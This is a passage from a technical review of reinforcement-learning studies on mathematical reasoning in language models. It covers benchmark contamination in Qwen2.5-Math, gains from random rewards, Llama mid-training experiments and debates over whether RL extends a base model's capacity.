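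Yan and colleagues did find a 7-point gain on AIME 2025. But their untrained model scored only 43.6% on MATH500, below even the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen-Math template. A poorly suited prompt probably lowered its score and so enlarged the gain. Their comparison with other trained models avoids this problem. Oat-Zero-7B had the highest AIME 2024 score of the earlier models they tested, at nearly twice PRIME-Zero's 17.0%. On AIME 2025 it scored 11.9%, behind PRIME-Zero's 12.8% and Open-Reasoner-Zero's 15.0%, so its lead seems specific to the 2024 exam.

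### Leaked questions

One possible reason is contamination. AIME 2024 was public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the questions and their solutions could have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each question and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows how often it did.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 40% | Llama-3.1-8B, given 60% |
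|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For AIME 2024, 20% is six questions. A model is very unlikely to produce the exact second half of a competition problem by chance, so these results are strong evidence that the model had seen many of the questions. Given only the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it also gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, it did so 2% of the time.

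Contamination raises the base model's score as well as the trained model's, so it doesn't automatically explain the difference between them. Oat-Zero-7B inherited the leaked questions from its base model, and the recipe's training questions came from MATH. Contamination could explain the gain only if reinforcement learning made the model better at retrieving answers it had already memorised.

The contrast between the two AIME exams fits that account, and so does the size of the gain, since two extra questions could easily come from the six that the model had memorised. A harder exam in 2025 could also explain the contrast, but in the ten-run test Oat-Zero-7B fell from 28.0% to 8.8%, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same base model, fell only from 52.3% to 39.0%.

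On Minerva, by contrast, the audit found almost no memorised questions, yet Oat-Zero-7B gained 17.1 points in the re-measurement by Hochlehnert and colleagues, its largest gain on any benchmark. Memorised questions can't explain much of that gain. Better formatting might explain some of it, because a model that reasons correctly but doesn't finish with a readable answer gets no credit.

### Gains from random rewards

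Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH500 even when the training rewards were unrelated to correctness, which makes gains on this benchmark harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose noticeably when they gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. It also rose when they rewarded answers that matched a common wrong answer. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

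Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because they raise a given token's probability about as often as they lower it. Wu and colleagues follow Shao's group in attributing the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Clipping blocks further increases once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, and further decreases once it has fallen by more than 20%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02. Clipping therefore never blocks its increases but can still block its decreases, so on balance its probability drifts upwards. According to Wu and colleagues, the tokens of memorised answers are often this probable already, so training on random rewards makes the model recite them more reliably.

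*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that re-tested Oat-Zero-7B, found support for this inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it gave higher probabilities to the correct MATH500 answers, while its predictions of the text as a whole got worse. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures got worse. The team traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, apparently because of better formatting, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

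In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as the cause. They have good evidence against clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Accuracy often improved when they switched clipping off.

Their argument that contamination doesn't explain the gain is weaker. They report that random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but didn't produce similar gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too. However, they also report that the distilled model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH500. The 1.5B result shows that contamination isn't enough by itself to produce the gain, but it may still be necessary.

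Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that already answer most training questions correctly. If *n* of *G* answers are correct, they calculate that random rewards destroy an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the advantage that the correct answers should have received. This loss gets smaller as *n* rises above half of *G*. However, the expression is also exactly the total advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers. Random rewards thus remove the whole useful signal on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't really explain why they improve.

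The gains may also be less solid than they look. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and details of the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment on the general model Qwen2.5-7B that fits this view. With the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, the model still reached 72.0% on MATH500, close to the 75.9% with correct rewards. With half of them reversed, so that the rewards carried no information, it learned nothing.

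### A test on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues tried to settle the matter with problems that could not have leaked, using arithmetic expressions randomly generated from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and validated it on 300 others, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations. Because the correct answers were often long decimals, the model would almost never have earned a 0/1 reward, so they used one that rose as the model's answer got closer to the correct value.

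Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The model trained on them earned a higher average reward than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

This is mildly encouraging for Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained with correct rewards, because the test shows that such rewards can improve the same base model on unseen problems. But long arithmetic with a graded reward is quite far from competition mathematics with a 0/1 reward, so the result provides little evidence about how much of the AIME gain is real.

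The test also does not prove that contamination causes the random-reward gains on MATH500. The arithmetic problems were new but hard for the model, and Chen and colleagues would expect random rewards to fail on hard problems regardless of contamination. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME questions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. A fairer test would use new problems that the model already solves most of the time before this training.

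## The Llama experiments on mathematical pretraining

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data unknown, it is hard to tell how much of Oat-Zero-7B's ability came from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their other main experiment. They took a base model that is weak at mathematics, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and compared three versions of it with different pretraining:

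- **Llama-3.2-3B** is the base model as Meta released it.
- **FineMath** is the same model after further pretraining on a large collection of mathematical web pages.
- **NuminaQA** is the FineMath model after two more passes over NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of competition problems with solutions. Liu and colleagues joined each question directly to its answer, because they suspect that Alibaba did this with Qwen2.5.

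They then trained each version with Dr. GRPO and the R1 template. The table gives scores before and after this training, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 → 3.3 | 2.4 → 7.2 | 6.4 → 10.0 | 6.3 → 11.0 | 1.3 → 2.2 | 3.3 → 6.8 |
| FineMath | 0.0 → 3.3 | 3.6 → 10.8 | 18.4 → 38.0 | 5.9 → 12.9 | 2.2 → 9.0 | 6.0 → 14.8 |
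| NuminaQA | 0.0 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 18.1 | 0.6 → 50.0 | 0.0 → 14.3 | 0.1 → 14.7 | 0.14 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for comparison | 6.7 | 15.7 | 38.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 17.1 |

The original model gained 3.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call minimal. The NuminaQA model finished with three times the original model's average, and ahead of Meta's instruction-tuned version.

More than half of the final gap between those two models comes from MATH500. Without that benchmark, the averages after training are 5.9% for the original model, 9.0% for FineMath and 13.5% for NuminaQA, so the order is the same but the differences are smaller. AIME 2024 is almost no help in comparing the models, since NuminaQA solved two questions and the other two solved one each.

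Liu and colleagues also compared Dr. GRPO with ordinary GRPO on Llama. Accuracy and answer length rose together under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length. They therefore suspect that GRPO's length bias caused the growth, though it could easily be mistaken for a model learning to reason at length after mathematical pretraining.

### Starting from almost nothing

NuminaQA had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest score after it. This is probably because of the prompt, since NuminaQA had just trained on plain questions followed by answers, without the tags that the R1 template uses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same trouble with this template. Liu and colleagues don't say which template they used for the Llama scores before reinforcement learning, but the R1 template seems likely because they trained with it.

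A near-zero score can be enough to get reinforcement learning started. NuminaQA answered three of the 500 MATH500 questions correctly. If its sampled answers were right at the same rate, about 5% of groups of eight would contain a correct one, and training could then reinforce whatever format produced it. But one of Hou's runs on a small OLMo-2 model started about as low and barely improved.

The prompt problem also makes NuminaQA's gain of 20.6 points hard to interpret. Some of that gain, perhaps most, may be ability the model already had but couldn't show under an unfamiliar template. Liu and colleagues make this point about Qwen2.5, but they don't report how well NuminaQA did without a template. The final scores are a safer comparison. They suggest that a model with more mathematical pretraining ends up better after reinforcement learning, but don't establish that reinforcement learning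 itself added more.

### The meaning of "RL ceiling"

Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematical pretraining improves the "RL ceiling", the accuracy at which reinforcement learning levels off. The scaling law of Khatri and colleagues, who fit an S-shaped curve to accuracy as training compute grows, gives a stricter definition: the ceiling is the curve's upper limit, the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that estimating this limit reliably requires runs long enough to approach it.

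The Llama curves show only where three particular runs levelled off. A run can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the base model. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that a Llama-3.2-3B model's accuracy fell late in training as its answers became very long. When they raised the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the same model kept improving through all 400 steps.

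Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, offer a more practical definition. They call it reachability:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\right]$$

Here θ₀ is the starting model, *B* is the training budget, 𝔄 is the set of allowed training procedures, *J* is the score and *U* is the randomness in training. Reachability is the best average score that any allowed procedure can achieve within the budget. The average is taken over *U*, so estimating it requires repeated runs, and Liu and colleagues report none for the Llama models.

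Repeated training runs matter most for the comparison between FineMath and NuminaQA, which finished only 5.9 points apart. Their 12-point difference on MATH500 is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain it, but a lucky training run might. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is more cautious about similar evidence. A model with extra training kept a lead of about two points on a coding benchmark through 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but the paper does not conclude from a single random seed that the extra training increased what reinforcement learning can add.

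Liu and colleagues also didn't train a control model on an equal amount of non-mathematical text. FineMath and NuminaQA had both more pretraining and more mathematics than the original model, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. NuminaQA adds both further mathematics and the question-and-answer format, so its lead over FineMath could come from either.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

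NuminaMath-1.5 may also contain some of the test questions, because both it and the benchmarks (AIME, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench) collect competition problems. Liu and colleagues don't report checking for overlap.

NuminaQA finished only 3.3 points above the original model on Minerva, which consists mostly of undergraduate science, but its average lead on the four competition benchmarks was 16.7 points. Leaked benchmark questions would produce this pattern, but practice on similar problems would explain it equally well. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 by having it complete half-finished benchmark questions, and the same test would be an easy way to find out whether questions leaked here. FineMath's improvement doesn't depend on NuminaMath-1.5, although web pages can contain benchmark questions too.

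### Further training of Llama and other models

Wang and colleagues studied the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B, with more controls. They call the extra stage mid-training, meaning training on selected text between ordinary pretraining and the final tuning. Like Liu and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning barely helped the model without this stage. The model tended to give a boxed answer immediately and then repeat itself up to the 4,096-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily under the same training.

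They then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens from different mathematical collections in separate runs. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of web text refined by a language model, significantly improved results after reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus, from the same FineMath project, helped only marginally, and the repetition continued. Every run used the same number of tokens, so extra training alone can't explain the difference.

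The weak FineMath result conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues, whose FineMath model finished with more than twice the original model's average. The prompt may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used a bare "Question" and "Answer" format in this comparison. They later found that training was more stable with a longer prompt that, like the R1 template, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. The two groups also used different algorithms, so the disagreement doesn't show that either result is wrong.

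*OctoThinker*'s experiments with question-and-answer data give qualified support to the NuminaQA result. Short worked answers drawn from web documents didn't improve on web text alone until Wang and colleagues added a little instruction-following data. Problems closer to the benchmarks worked better, but the benefit stopped growing once they made up about 30% of the mixture. Wang and colleagues included NuminaMath-1.5 in the data for their final models because it resembles competition benchmarks.

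They also found that more mid-training can help even when it doesn't raise the base model's score. Versions mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. Their best 3B Llama model, mid-trained on 220 billion tokens in total, matched Qwen2.5-3B after the same reinforcement learning. The Llama model had also trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so part of its success came from imitating a stronger model.

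The pattern holds beyond one small Llama model. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens of mid-training data. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12% to between 29% and 42%. For most models, reinforcement learning alone was far less effective and left AIME scores near zero.

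*PRISM* also nearly supplies the control that the Llama experiment lacked. Including science text in mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a science benchmark during reinforcement learning, while changing the questions used for reinforcement learning changed results by less than 2 points. So the subject of the earlier text seems to matter as well as its quantity. Its form matters too. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models trained on text with added reasoning did substantially better after reinforcement learning than those trained on the raw text.

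### Experiments with known pretraining

To know exactly what their models had seen, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems. They varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story setting, and included only the simplest problems from that setting. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. They also found that, for the same total compute, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

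Shen and colleagues used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on generated reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. They could forecast a model's puzzle accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning from its prediction error after pretraining, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model, at checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

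These studies support Liu and colleagues' general claim better than the Llama experiment does, but their toy problems are far from competition mathematics.

Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2 7B, a full-sized model whose developers had released checkpoints from throughout its training. They ran reinforcement learning from many of these checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Two checkpoints that scored 3.5% beforehand reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. This is good evidence that a low starting score is a poor predictor of what training can achieve.

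They also compared correct rewards with random ones, using 500 steps in each run.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | not given here | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

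The mean gain of 26.8 points from random rewards at the last of these checkpoints came from four of eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The mean effect was also unstable across twelve mid-training checkpoints, ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain. Since the problems were new, leaked answers can't explain the improvement.

Mao and colleagues think training helps a model use skills it already has, although they acknowledge that the model may just be learning a better way to produce answers. One of their results fits either explanation. They replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

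Their results also show that a single run can be misleading. At the end of pretraining, four runs with correct rewards finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. The task and model differ from those in the Llama experiment, but a 29-point spread suggests that the 5.9-point gap between FineMath and NuminaQA might not hold up in repeated runs.

### Whether reinforcement learning solves new problems

If pretraining limits what reinforcement learning (RL) can reach, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly everything that its RL-trained version can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k with up to 1,024 answers per question. The RL-trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew.

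Yue and colleagues included Oat-Zero-7B among the models they tested. On AIME 2024 it began nearly 30% ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the base model eventually passed it, even though both received the prompt used in training, which suits the base model poorly. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, stayed above the same base model throughout.

A model with hundreds of attempts could guess some AIME answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues removed the easily guessed questions for another 7B base model and read its answers to the hardest ones it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the model had a valid derivation for five of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, though memorised questions may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this exam.

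Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, answer that a better procedure can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's capacity. Their method finds questions that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, because GRPO has little or nothing to reinforce on them. It then fine-tunes the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a stronger model before running GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

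This method is useful, but it hardly refutes Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary reinforcement learning are more interesting, because the small average change combines large gains and large losses. Pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500.

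The better evidence against a fixed limit comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used no teacher during reinforcement learning. They pretrained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 improved on those problems and on still harder ones. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

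Both sides can therefore be right about different problems. Oat-Zero-7B trained on MATH questions, which its base model already handled well, so training unsurprisingly mostly made correct answers more frequent. It is harder to tell whether the same happened with the Llama models, because Liu and colleagues don't report pass@k for the three versions. A high pass@k for the NuminaQA version before reinforcement learning would mean that, after the extra pretraining, the model could already produce most of the correct answers within k attempts.
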